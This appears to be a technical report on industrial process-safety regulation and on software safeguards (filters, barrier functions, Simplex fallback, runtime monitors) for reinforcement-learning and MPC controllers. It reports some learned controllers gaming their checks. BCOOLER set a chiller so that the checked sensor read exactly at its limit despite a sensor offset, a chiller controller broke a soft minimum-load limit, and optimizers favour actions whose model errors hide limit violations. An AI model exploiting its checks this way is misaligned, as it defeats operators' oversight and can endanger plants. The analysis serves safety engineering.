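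A similar limit applies to the first number in the calculation. According to HSE, engineers may not assume that an ordinary controller has a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour, or about one failure in 11 years. The reactor's figure of once in ten years is therefore close to the lowest rate they can assume. Kenexis explains that assuming a lower rate in effect makes the control loop a SIL 1 safety system, with all the work such a system requires.

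Clause 9.3.4 also limits how many parts of one scenario can depend on the ordinary control system. Marszal's example is a fired heater whose tubes overheat because the flow through them drops. Three things may run through the control system:

- the loop that controls the flow
- an alarm for hot tubes
- an automatic function that turns the flame down to a minimum

Engineers can count both the alarm and the minimum flame if a pump outside the control system causes the problem, but only one of them if the flow loop causes it.

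This is a compromise, since complete independence would allow only one of these. Marszal's calculations support it when the two functions share only the central processor and each has its own sensor, input card, output card and final device. Together, they can then reduce the risk by a factor of 100. Adding a third function could not raise this to 1,000, because a processor failure would disable all three. A standby processor doesn't solve the problem, because it takes over only if the system detects that the first one has failed.

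HSE's guide, written when parts of IEC 61508 were still drafts, is stricter. It treats a failure of ordinary control as part of how an accident starts, and it does not count ordinary control as reducing the risk.

### Changing the plant under the OSHA rule

OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) aims to prevent or reduce the effects of chemical accidents. It requires employers to write down safe upper and lower limits for quantities such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, and to work out what happens outside them. Operating procedures must explain how to avoid or correct deviations from those limits.

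According to *Process Safety Management Definitions*, the designers of a new plant set these limits, and the owner revises them as experience accumulates. Such revisions should go through management of change, a formal review that OSHA requires before an employer alters the chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures of a covered process. The only exception is a replacement that meets the same design specification, such as a new valve of the same type.

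The review must cover the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new procedures, how long the change will last and who must approve it. The employer must also train the affected workers before the changed process starts. Temporary changes need the same attention because they have caused a number of catastrophes, according to OSHA's guidance.

Suppose the reactor's owner wants to feed it 5 per cent faster. The control-room screen may still show the normal pressure of 10 bar, but more feed gives off more heat, and the relief valve may be too small for the vapor that a cooling failure would now produce. More unreacted liquid may also remain after a trip, so the pressure could rise by more than 1.2 bar. The engineers would have to check both before raising the feed rate.

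The guidance counts "computer program revisions" as changes, along with new operating conditions meant to improve yield or quality. This describes most of the controllers discussed so far, although this part of the rule is not binding. The guidance also lets operators adjust the process freely within the established limits. An optimizer that stays within those limits would not need a new review for each setpoint, so the review at installation has to cover every combination of setpoints the optimizer could choose.

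The rule applies only to some hazardous processes, such as those with at least 1,500 pounds of hydrogen sulfide or, usually, at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid. It exempts fuel that a workplace burns only for its own use, unless the fuel is part of a process with another listed chemical. The rule therefore probably does not cover some boilers and gas turbines in power stations.

### The duty to prove safety in Europe

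The EU's Seveso III Directive is named after an Italian town where a reactor overheated in July 1976. The reactor's pressure-relief disc burst, and the contents, including highly toxic dioxin, spread over the surrounding area.

Article 5 of the directive, *General obligations of the operator*, requires companies to take "all necessary measures" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. They must also be able to prove to the authorities at any time that they have done so. The directive sets no numerical target, such as one accident in 100,000 years, so companies and national regulators must decide which measures are enough.

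The sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances, which the directive calls upper-tier, must also write a safety report under Article 10. The report must identify possible major accidents and show that the company has a working system to prevent them. Before making a change that could significantly affect these hazards, the company must review the report and tell the authorities about any update.

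Companies often use the technical standards to show that they have met these legal duties. Britain kept its version of the Seveso rules after leaving the EU. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* tells inspectors to compare a site's safety systems with IEC 61511 or an equivalent, which may be the company's own standard. The site's COMAH report must link each safety instrumented system directly to the hazard it protects against. For the reactor, the company would have to show that the trip can stop the rise in pressure, not just state that the site has SIL 2 trips.

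### Damage that takes years

Trips and alarms protect the reactor against changes that take seconds or minutes. Corrosion can take years, and a pipe can become dangerously thin without any measurement reaching its trip point.

Many plants set integrity operating windows, which are limits on the conditions that affect how fast equipment deteriorates. These limits depend on time as well as on the measured value, because damage occurs when a plant stays outside them for long enough (Inspectioneering Journal, 2011). The American Petroleum Institute (API) covers them in a recommended practice, API RP 584, *Integrity Operating Windows*, whose current edition was published in 2021.

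API RP 584 defines three kinds of limit. Crossing a critical limit calls for immediate action because serious damage could follow quickly. Crossing a standard limit calls for correction within a set time. Informational limits help specialists follow slower trends and may not need a response from the operator.

Suppose a pipe has 2.4 millimetres of steel to spare and loses 0.1 millimetres a year. It should last 24 years, and inspectors plan to measure it again in ten. An optimizer then raises the temperature by 15 °C to improve the yield, which triples the rate of corrosion. The pipe now lasts eight years and could leak before the next inspection. The temperature may never come near its trip point, and the small rise would probably look normal to an operator. A standard limit on the monthly average temperature would catch the change, provided that someone tells the inspectors when the temperature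 exceeds it.

These windows do not replace the other limits. API excludes product quality and vessel design pressure from them, and normally leaves out rotating equipment such as pumps. The windows also do not usually cover damage from short, unexpected upsets. Engineers have to prevent that damage through material choice, design and operating procedures.

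## How does software keep a learned controller within its limits?

Hardware trips act only after a measurement crosses a limit. Software can act earlier, by restricting what a learned controller may do or by changing how it learns. The simplest methods need almost no knowledge of the plant, but they protect only the valve or setpoint they restrict. Stronger methods can keep a level or pressure within its limit if their model of the plant and the sensors are accurate enough.

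A single tank can illustrate how most of these methods work. It has a floor area of 10 square metres, and its liquid level is 4.0 metres and must stay below 4.5 metres. A learned controller chooses the net inflow (the flow in minus the flow out). Each cubic metre added raises the level by 10 centimetres.

### Fixed bounds and rate limits

Engineers can put a fixed bound on the controller's action, as ENEOS Materials did with its rule-based limits at Yokkaichi. If the net inflow may never exceed 0.5 cubic metres a minute, a few lines of code can enforce that bound whatever the neural network outputs. The code doesn't require a model of the tank or an understanding of the network.

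But the level can still exceed its limit when the inflow is bounded. At 0.5 cubic metres a minute, the level rises by 5 centimetres a minute and reaches the limit in ten minutes. The only fixed bound that would always prevent this is a net inflow of zero, and then the controller could never fill the tank.

A rate limit restricts how fast the action may change. It prevents sudden swings and gives the lower control loops time to settle, but it can also delay an emergency correction. Suppose the net inflow to a tank can fall by at most 0.1 cubic metres a minute, each minute. Reducing it from 0.5 cubic metres a minute to zero then takes five minutes, during which the tank gains another 1.25 cubic metres and the level rises by 12.5 centimetres. If the controller starts to close the valve at 4.4 metres, the level reaches 4.525. Engineers can allow faster moves in the safe direction, but they have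 to know which direction that is. It's obvious for a tank but less clear for a distillation column, where cutting the heat lowers the pressure but can also leave light material in the bottom product.

### Penalties and constraints in training

RL can take account of limits while the policy is still learning. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) uses the simplest form, a weighted sum to minimize:

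J = J_op + κ J_safe,

where J_op is the operating cost, J_safe measures how badly the system breaks its safety limits, and κ sets the weight of safety. The paper explains why it does not treat the limits as absolute during training. An absolute limit tells the algorithm only whether an action was allowed. A penalty that grows with the size of the violation also shows which changes would reduce it.

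The weight is hard to choose. If κ is too low, the policy accepts violations in exchange for savings, and if it is too high, the policy may learn to do almost nothing. Constrained RL replaces the weight with an acceptable amount of violation, d:

maximize E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d.

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ is a safety cost such as minutes spent above a limit, E is the average over many runs, and γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. Algorithms usually solve this through the Lagrangian, which puts a price λ on violations:

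L(π, λ) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] − λ (E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The algorithm improves the policy π at the current price, measures the resulting violation C, and then adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)).

Suppose the allowance d is one minute a day above a temperature limit, the current policy averages three minutes, and the step size η is 0.5. The penalty for each minute above the limit then rises by 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1 for the next round of training. It keeps rising until the average falls to one minute.

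*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) points out that penalties in the reward do not guarantee that every decision stays within the limits. The review lists Lagrangian methods among the proposed remedies, but the constraint above still limits only the average violation. Ignoring the discount γ, a policy that exceeds the limit for one minute every day has the same average violation as one that exceeds it for ten hours once in 600 days. Conditional value at risk is a stricter measure that averages over only the worst share of runs. If a policy exceeds a pressure limit by 10 bar in only one run out of 100, its average excess is 0.1 bar, but the average over its worst five runs is 2 bar. Bloor and colleagues describe supply-chain studies in which using this measure greatly reduced the worst losses, often with a small loss of average profit. However, it is still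 an average, and it is calculated from runs in the simulator where the policy trained.

A learned controller can break a limit that its reward treats as soft. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha, 2025) describes a learned controller for the cooling plant at an Australian university and ranks the plant's limits by importance. The controller received a large negative reward until it met the most important limits, and saving electricity counted only after that. The paper describes no live trial, but over a two-month evaluation the controller used 28 per cent less electricity than the university's existing rules. However, it ran chillers below their minimum load, which was one of the soft limits, more often than those rules did, in short periods when the buildings needed little cooling.

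Some designers add a separate check after training. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026) includes a heat pump's obligations to the electricity grid in the reward, but also uses a filter because the reward cannot guarantee that the controller meets them. According to research cited in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), correcting a cooling policy's actions before they reached the equipment reduced temperature violations in data centers far more than adjusting the reward did.

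### Rejecting actions in two cooling plants

DeepMind, Google and the cooling-equipment company Trane tried this kind of check on real equipment. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials at a university campus and at a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The controller, BCOOLER, chose 12 settings for a plant that chills water, including water temperatures, flows and the number of pumps to run.

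Every five minutes, the software built a list of candidate actions. Even four values for each continuous setting would give about 10 million combinations. The software discarded combinations that broke any of 59 constraints on the actions themselves, such as a permitted temperature range, and kept at most 100,000. It could guarantee that actions met these constraints because checking them required no prediction.

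Another 24 constraints applied to later sensor readings, which the software had to predict. Ten neural networks, identical except for their starting weights and the order of their training data, predicted the energy use and the constrained readings for each candidate over the next 15 minutes. A candidate stayed on the list only if

μ + ασ ≤ u,

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation, u is the limit, and α was 1 in the trials. Suppose the limit on the water temperature is 45 °F. A candidate with an average prediction of 44.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3 passes, at 44.9. With the same average and a standard deviation of 0.6 it fails, at 45.2. The networks tend to disagree more about actions that are rare in their data, so unfamiliar actions need a larger margin.

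From the remaining candidates, the software usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after again adding a penalty for disagreement. Five per cent of the time, it instead tried an action that looked promising but uncertain, to collect more varied data. The networks retrained every day.

Luo and colleagues state that this test enforces the constraints on sensor readings if the prediction model is correct. But ten networks trained on the same records can all make the same mistake, and σ is then small when it should be large. One standard deviation is also a small margin. Even if the prediction errors followed a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, a candidate that only just passed the test would break the limit about one time in six.

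### Missing limits and conflicting ones

The people who ran the buildings could tell whether a situation broke a rule, but they could not list every rule in advance. They had never had to write their limits down as mathematics. One temperature limit depended on six other quantities, some of which could change over time. A filter cannot enforce a limit that nobody has entered, so an action that breaks only that limit passes every check.

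Some of the limits the engineers wrote down conflicted. At times no candidate action satisfied them all, and Trane's rule-based controller took over until the engineers had found the conflict. The engineers also found that Trane's controller was taking actions that the constraints forbade BCOOLER to take, so they worked with Trane to relax those constraints. That was reasonable in a cooling plant, but in a chemical plant the old controller might have been crossing limits that it should have obeyed too.

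A more basic fault was that the early models learned to ignore the proposed action. Trane's controller had kept many settings constant for months, so the networks could predict the records well from the weather and the building's demand alone. A filter built on such a model can't distinguish a safe candidate from an unsafe one, because the model predicts nearly the same outcome for both.

The usual measure of prediction error did not reveal this fault, because the predictions matched the records. Luo and colleagues had to write tests of cause and effect. In one, they took a moment when demand was low and two chillers were running, changed the number of running chillers to one, and checked whether the predicted energy use changed as engineers would expect. They eventually tested a few dozen such relationships. To pass the tests, they gave each network fewer inputs, using 50 of the 176 available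 readings, and trained only on data that BCOOLER had generated, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller. Some of these changes increased the ordinary prediction error.

The 15-minute horizon was also too short for deciding whether to stop a chiller. Chillers were not supposed to switch on or off more than once every two hours, so stopping one could cause a shortage of cooling long after the model's predictions ended. The engineers wrote rules for that decision instead of leaving it to the learned model.

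### What the cooling trials achieved

Each trial lasted three months. BCOOLER and Trane's controller ran the plant on alternate days, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand, leaving out the first two hours after each handover. BCOOLER saved about 9 per cent of the energy at the university and 13 per cent at the commercial building. Trane had tuned its controller beforehand, so the savings might be larger at an average plant. BCOOLER kept sensor readings within their limits about as often as Trane's controller did. Neither did so all the time, partly because some limits were too tight for either to meet.

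These results are unusually well documented, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that they come from two live experiments, not from long-term, widespread use.

The method grew out of earlier work at Google's data centers. Google introduced an advisory system in 2016, but operators found that entering its recommendations took too much effort. By August 2018 the software was controlling the cooling directly. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), it eliminated low-confidence actions and checked the rest against limits set by the operators. The data center's local control system then checked the chosen action against its own limits. If the AI broke a limit, the system switched to a neutral state, and conventional rules could take over without a sudden change in the settings. Operators could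 also switch the AI off at any time.

Savings in the data centers rose from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. Google had kept the AI within a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings in return. The survey for economists does not count this system as confirmed RL, because public sources do not establish whether it used RL or a form of predictive control. The safeguards would work the same way with either method.

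Cooling a building is much less hazardous than running a chemical process. A bad decision makes people uncomfortable or, at worst, overheats servers, and Luo and colleagues say that a small amount of violation of the limits was acceptable. That tolerance made a one-standard-deviation margin and daily experiments on the real plant reasonable, but either would be hard to justify when controlling the pressure in a reactor.

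### A barrier around the tank

A control barrier function gives a stronger guarantee by limiting how fast the plant may approach a limit. The closer it gets, the slower it must go. For the tank, let h be the remaining margin, 4.5 minus the level. The rule is

dh/dt ≥ −kh,

so the margin may shrink by at most a fraction k of itself per minute. With k at 0.1, the level may rise by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 metres a minute when it stands at 4.0 metres. Over 10 square metres, that is a net inflow of 0.5 cubic metres a minute. At 4.25 metres the permitted inflow is 0.25, and at 4.5 it is zero.

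If the controller always uses the full allowance, the margin after t minutes is

h(t) = 0.5 e^(−0.1t).

The gap between the level and its limit is 0.18 metres after ten minutes and 0.02 after half an hour, but it never reaches zero. The proof doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, because the filter changes any proposal that breaks the rule. When the level is 4.0 metres, the filter allows a proposed inflow of 0.3 but reduces a proposed 0.8 to 0.5. With several valves, it solves a small optimization problem to find the permitted action closest to the proposal.

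The formula assumes that the filter adjusts the flow continuously. If it acts only every T minutes, the margin shrinks to 1 − 0.1T times its previous value over each interval. This is safe for intervals of up to ten minutes. At 15 minutes, the level could rise by 0.75 metres before the next check, when only 0.5 metres remain.

It also assumes that the level reading is accurate. Suppose the sensor shows 4.0 metres when the true level is 4.2. The true margin is 0.3 metres, so the filter should allow 0.3 cubic metres a minute, but it allows 0.5.

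| Sensor reading (m) | True level (m) | Net inflow the filter allows (m³/min) | Correct allowance (m³/min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4.2 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4.3 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 4.7 | 0 | −0.2 (drain the tank) |

The proof applies only to the measured level, so the true level can settle at 4.7 metres, 20 centimetres above the limit, even though the filter follows its rule at every moment.

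Something similar happened in the cooling trials, where the temperature sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe. The engineers used the main sensor to check the 45 °F limit, and BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F so that the main sensor would read exactly 45 °F. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction for a badly calibrated sensor, and it is one if the main sensor was right. But the difference between the readings doesn't show which sensor was wrong. If the main sensor was reading 2 °F low, the water was really at 47 °F, above the limit.

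If engineers know that the level sensor is never more than 0.2 metres off, they can set the filter's limit at 4.3 metres and give up 2 cubic metres of storage. But a stuck or failed sensor has no known maximum error. At Texas City the indicator showed a falling level while the column filled, and a barrier filter using that reading would have allowed more and more inflow.

Errors in the model have the same effect as errors in the sensor. If the outlet partly clogs and drains 0.3 cubic metres a minute less than the filter's model predicts, the level can settle at 4.8 metres even with a perfect sensor.

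The rate k also needs to be chosen carefully. At 0.5 per minute, the filter would allow an inflow of 2.5 cubic metres a minute at a level of 4.0 metres, and the valve would then have to cut the inflow very quickly. Dzhumageldyev, Airaldi and Dabiri (2025), in *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions*, say that choosing this part of the rule is challenging and depends on the problem. They let an RL algorithm adjust the rate from data, and tested this on a simple simulated object that had to avoid obstacles.

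### When the model inside the filter is learned

Most plants don't have an exact model to put into a barrier function. Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, at the automation company ABB and the Swedish university KTH, start with a rough linear model and learn its errors during operation (*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, 2026). They use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each prediction an error band. The filter permits only actions that are safe for every error within the band. As data accumulate, the band narrows and the filter permits more actions.

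In a simulation of three connected tanks, the levels left their permitted range of 45 to 87 per cent without the safety layer. With it, the levels stayed within that range for the whole run of about 2,000 seconds.

The guarantee is a probability, and it depends on the error band containing the true value as often as intended. Tonini and colleagues checked this on a simpler simulated system, using bands that should have contained the true value 95 per cent of the time. The bands contained it about 34 per cent of the time with one common family of settings and 74.5 per cent with another. The method includes a correction that widens the bands until they cover 95 per cent of a separate set of data. This works for conditions like those in the data, but a plant fault may produce quite different conditions.

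When no action satisfies the safety condition, the filter relaxes the condition, with a large penalty in the optimization, and still returns an action. The proof doesn't cover these cases, so engineers would want an alarm whenever one occurs.

### Planning an escape before acting

A predictive safety filter looks several steps ahead, as MPC does. It takes the learned controller's proposed action u_L and searches for a series of actions u₀, u₁, … that solves

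minimize ‖u₀ − u_L‖²,

subject to the predicted plant staying within all its limits at each step and ending in a region where engineers know how to keep it safe. If the proposal fits into such a plan, the filter applies it unchanged. Otherwise it applies the closest action that does fit. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) describes this as modifying the proposal "as little as necessary". The remaining steps form a backup plan. If the filter finds no new plan at the next step, it can continue with the old one.

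The slow valve in the tank shows why the extra work can pay off. If the net inflow u can fall by only 0.1 cubic metres a minute, each minute, stopping it raises the level by

u² / (2 × 0.1 × 10) = 0.5u² metres.

With half a metre of room, the largest safe inflow is 1.0 cubic metre a minute, ignoring any delay before the valve starts to close. The barrier rule with k at 0.1 allowed only half of that. With k at 0.5 it allowed 2.5 cubic metres a minute. The valve would take 25 minutes to close from that flow, and the level would rise another 3.1 metres in that time. A predictive filter can therefore allow more inflow than a barrier rule with k set too low, and still reject inflows that a rule with k set too high would allow.

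An earlier method, shielding, keeps a learned controller within its limits in systems with a limited number of states and actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) includes a simulated water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The inflow switch has to stay in position for three time steps after each change, so the shield must block some actions well before the tank is full. In this small example, reinforcement learning algorithms reached the best policy with or without the shield, but they reached it sooner with the shield.

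The backup plan can fail if the predictions behind it are wrong. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) describes a filter designed to make each action safe with respect to the prediction model, with a conservative margin for the model's error. A predictive filter also has to finish its search before the next action is due, which becomes harder as the plant gets larger and the plan longer.

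### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture switches between two controllers instead of correcting the learned controller's actions. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers originally proposed the architecture for testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. It has a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple controller that engineers do trust, and a monitor that decides which of the two is in charge. The high-performance controller can be a neural network of any size, because the safety argument rests on the simple controller and the monitor.

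The monitor has to switch to the fallback controller while the fallback can still keep the plant within its limits. Suppose the tank's net inflow is capped at 0.5 cubic metres a minute, the monitor checks the level once a minute, and the fallback closes the slow valve. The level can rise by 5 centimetres before the next check and by another 12.5 centimetres while the valve closes. To keep the level from exceeding 4.5 metres, the monitor must therefore switch at 4.325 metres, or at 4.125 metres if the sensor may read 0.2 metres low.

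The more states the fallback controller can recover from, the more freedom the learned controller gets. If the fallback is weak, the monitor has to switch to it early and often. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* by keeping several fallback controllers and using whichever suits the current conditions. In their tests on mobile robots, the system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

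After a fallback takes over, the software also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a monitor that does this once the system is safe and stable. If the learned controller then repeats its mistake, control can switch back and forth between the two. BCOOLER's software handed control to Trane's rules if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or found no permitted action. Either company could also switch BCOOLER off by hand, and the rule for returning control was then stricter, because someone at Trane had to turn it back on. The constraint trigger acted after a violation, whereas a true Simplex monitor acts before one. Acting afterward is acceptable when the violation is water that is slightly too warm.

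Engineers can also test a policy before deciding whether to run it or rely on the fallback. In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) subject trained policies to simulated sensor noise, delays, drift and process faults. They count a policy as unsafe if it fails in more than 5 per cent of the conditions expected in use. The software estimates each policy's failure rate and adds a correction based on how far the software underestimated the risk of 500 other policies. It then approves the policy, rejects it, or abstains and leaves a PID controller or MPC in charge.

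In simulations of a paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman plant, 4.4 per cent of the approved policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best alternative method. The mathematical guarantee is only that the software has at most a 10 per cent chance of approving an unsafe policy. It assumes that the new policy resembles the 500 others and that the plant will operate under the test conditions. A failure in these tests means a low overall score, not an accident, but a hazardous plant would still need evidence about events much rarer than a 5 per cent threshold can cover.

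### The cost on real equipment

Most of these results come from simulation, and tests on physical process equipment are rare. One of the closest examples uses the heat pump of an electric car. In *Experimental demonstration of time-efficient auto-Calibration of a vehicle thermal management system*, Garg, Silvas and Willems (2026) used an RL algorithm to search for the most efficient subcooling setpoint while the car stood on a test bench in a climate chamber. Subcooling is how far the refrigerant cools below its condensing temperature. Ordinary PID loops controlled the valve and the compressor. A barrier function with a learned model restricted each experimental step so that the pressure after the compressor stayed within its limit.

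The algorithm found settings with efficiency within 2 per cent of the true optimum in every validation test, and it needed 69 per cent less time than conventional calibration. So the safety method reduced efficiency by at most 2 per cent here, and some of that loss was probably ordinary learning error. But the limit was fairly easy to stay within. In one test, the paper's figures put the best subcooling at about 14 degrees, while the pressure would have reached the 2,100-kilopascal limit only at about 25. The result doesn't show how much a barrier reduces efficiency when the best operating point is on the limit, as it often is in a refinery.

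The evidence from the wheeled loader comes from a harder setting, though the loader is a vehicle and not a process. Its designers trained the policy without safety constraints, then ran it behind a predictive filter on the real machine in construction-site conditions. When the filter intervenes, it can push the loader off its planned path.

Interventions like these can reduce performance by more than the safety margin alone would. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2025) write in *Safety Filtering While Training* that adding a filter only after training often makes a controller perform worse and handle disturbances less well. Because the policy was trained without the filter's corrections, it may repeatedly propose an action that the filter changes each time. They study training the policy with the filter in place, but such a policy may come to depend on the filter and behave badly if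 someone switches it off. Jäger and colleagues mention another problem, chattering, in which the filter's corrections make the action jump back and forth. In a plant, chattering would wear out valves and disturb the control loops around them.

The largest cost probably comes from the margins that engineers add for errors in the model and sensors. In the earlier example of a plant that earns more the hotter it runs, raising the setpoint from 95.34 to 97.67 increased production by 2.4 per cent. If a filter held the temperature 1 unit lower to allow for such errors, the owner would lose 43 per cent of that gain. An owner will therefore want to reduce the margin once the controller has run well for a while. In 2018, Gamble and Gao planned to widen the AI's operating range as the technology matured, to save more energy.

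## How does an optimizer turn a model's errors into bad control?

An optimizer favors actions whose benefits the model overestimates or whose dangers it underestimates, so a safety margin that covers the model's average error can still be too small.

### Why the chosen action looks better than it is

Suppose a controller compares 100,000 actions, the most that BCOOLER's software kept on its list, and all of them would really save the same amount of energy. Each of the model's predictions has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero. On average, the highest prediction is about 4.4 standard deviations too high. If one standard deviation is 1 per cent of the energy bill, the model overstates the saving from the top-ranked action by about 4.4 percentage points, which is more than many owners hope to gain.

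The overestimate grows with the number of actions compared, quickly at first and then slowly. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives averages of 0.85 standard deviations for three actions and 1.54 for ten, from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives calculated values of 3.85 for 10,000 actions and 4.86 for a million.

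The effect doesn't depend on the normal distribution. Let p be an action's predicted value and v its true value, and suppose each prediction is right on average. Call the action with the highest prediction w and the truly best action b. Then p_w is at least p_b, and v_w is at most v_b, so

p_w − v_w ≥ p_b − v_b.

The right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side, the overestimate for the chosen action, can't average less than zero. This average overestimate shrinks when the actions differ in true value, because the action with the highest estimate is then usually the best one. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, report that this pattern still held after they fixed an error in their simulation.

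If all the actions are equally good, the owner is disappointed but no worse off. Choosing the action with the highest prediction does harm when the model's predictions are less accurate for some actions than for others. For example, 1,000 familiar actions might each have a true value of 0 and a typical prediction error of 0.1, while 1,000 unfamiliar ones each have a true value of −2 and a typical error of 1. The highest prediction would then average about 0.3 among the familiar actions and about 1.2 among the unfamiliar ones. The optimizer would almost always choose an unfamiliar action, even though all of them are worse than the familiar ones.

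The same selection weakens safety limits. Suppose the pressure limit is 11 bar, and 1,000 profitable actions would each raise the pressure to 11.5 bar. If the prediction error has a standard deviation of 0.2 bar, the model will predict a pressure below 11 bar for about six of these actions, and they will pass the safety check. An optimizer maximizing profit will then choose one of the six.

The errors are usually correlated, because nearly identical valve settings have nearly the same error. 100,000 candidates may therefore behave like a much smaller number of independent ones. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average overestimate falls from 4.4 to 4.4√(1 − ρ) standard deviations, or 2.2 when ρ is 0.75. With perfect correlation, the overestimate disappears because the error shifts every prediction equally and the ranking stays correct. Negative correlation makes the overestimate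 larger.

An error that is the same for every action is still dangerous near a limit. If the model predicts every temperature 3 degrees too low, the optimizer may rank the actions correctly and still allow some that exceed the limit by up to 3 degrees.

### A freedom that exists only in the model

Conventional MPC in refineries has a well-known version of this problem. Its model contains a table of gains. A gain is the amount one output eventually changes when one input moves by one unit. Engineers estimate the gains from plant tests, so each has a small error.

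Suppose two valves each affect two outputs. Opening either valve by one unit raises the first output by 1. In the model, opening the first valve by one unit raises the second output by 1, and opening the second valve by one unit raises it by 1.02. The two valves have almost the same effect, so their gains are nearly collinear.

The optimizer now has to raise output two by 0.1 without changing output one. The valves must move by equal and opposite amounts to keep output one fixed, and each unit of this movement changes output two by only 0.02. The optimizer therefore moves the first valve by −5 and the second by +5. If the last gain is really 0.98, output two changes by −5 + 4.9 = −0.1. A 4 per cent error in one gain has made the controller push output two in the wrong direction, using very large valve moves.

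Feedback makes this worse. Output two is now 0.2 below its target, so the controller moves the valves by another −10 and +10, and the gap grows to 0.4. The gap keeps doubling until a valve reaches the end of its range. If the last gain were 1.03 instead, the controller would overshoot by 0.05 and then converge, because it would be moving output two in the right direction.

MPC's usual penalty on large moves only slows this drift. If the controller minimizes the squared error in output two plus 0.001 times the squared moves, its first move shrinks from 5 units to 0.83, but it moves again in the same direction each time it recalculates.

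O'Connor, Lim and Elnawawi (2022), in *A Simple Discretization Scheme for Gain Matrix Conditioning*, describe the problem from experience at the Burnaby refinery in British Columbia and in control consulting. They measure it with the relative gain, which for two inputs and two outputs is

1 / (1 − G₁₂G₂₁ / (G₁₁G₂₂)),

where G₁₂ is the effect of input two on output one, and so on. They suggest about 12 as a reasonable upper limit. The valve example scores 51 with the model's gains and −49 with the true ones.

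In one illustration, lowering an output's upper limit slightly, from 1.2 to 1.0, moves the optimizer's target for the first input from −10 to +10 and its target for the second from +10 to 0.05. An operator would hardly expect such a small change to move the plant so far.

The main case is a debutanizer, a column that separates butane and lighter material from heavier hydrocarbons, with gains fitted to simulated training data. Two of the outputs indicate the amount of heavy material in the top product. One is an analyzer's measurement of it, and the other is a pressure-corrected temperature. In the real column, no combination of inputs can change one without the other, but their fitted gains differ slightly. The highest relative gain in the model is about 119.

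This may cause no trouble for months. Then the analyzer drifts, and the controller tries to lower one of the two measurements while raising the other. With properly matched gains, the optimizer would drop the less important target. With the raw gains, it exploits a small difference between them and drives the column in unreasonable directions. O'Connor and colleagues warn that engineers may conclude that the model is inaccurate and test the plant again. This is unlikely to help, because a new test also has random errors and will probably produce another small difference that isn't real.

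### Repairing the gains

O'Connor and colleagues instead scale each gain to a size between 0 and 1 and round it to the nearest value in the series 1, 0.917, 0.840 and so on, in which each value is 11/12 of the one before. Any two inputs then have either exactly the same relative effects on two outputs or clearly different ones. No gain changes by more than 4.35 per cent. In the valve example, rounding makes all four gains equal, so the optimizer stops trying to move output two separately.

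In the debutanizer model, the method turned 10 of 13 problem pairs into exact matches and brought the other three within the limit. It also cut the number of badly conditioned combinations of three inputs and three outputs from 34 to 2. But a gain near a rounding boundary can be rounded the wrong way, which removes a real degree of freedom or leaves a false one. O'Connor and colleagues therefore treat rounding as a first step, before engineers check the gains against plant data and their knowledge of the process. They also mention a case at Mitsubishi in which engineers removed a gain that seemed too small to matter and the controller became unstable.

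A model can also be sound until a sensor fails. In *Improved Gain Conditioning for Linear Model Predictive Control*, Harb, Sanborn and colleagues studied a catalytic cracking unit, which uses hot catalyst to break heavy oil into gasoline and other light products. Its controller has 8 inputs and 13 outputs. With all 13 measurements, no input duplicated the others, but in 4 of the 13 cases, removing a single measurement made inputs nearly duplicate each other. For example, the settings for light and heavy gas oil have similar effects on most outputs, and one measurement responds only to the light gas oil setting. Without that measurement, the effects of the two settings are nearly proportional, differing by a factor of about 1.2. A failed sensor can therefore make the controller erratic when operators also have less information about the plant.

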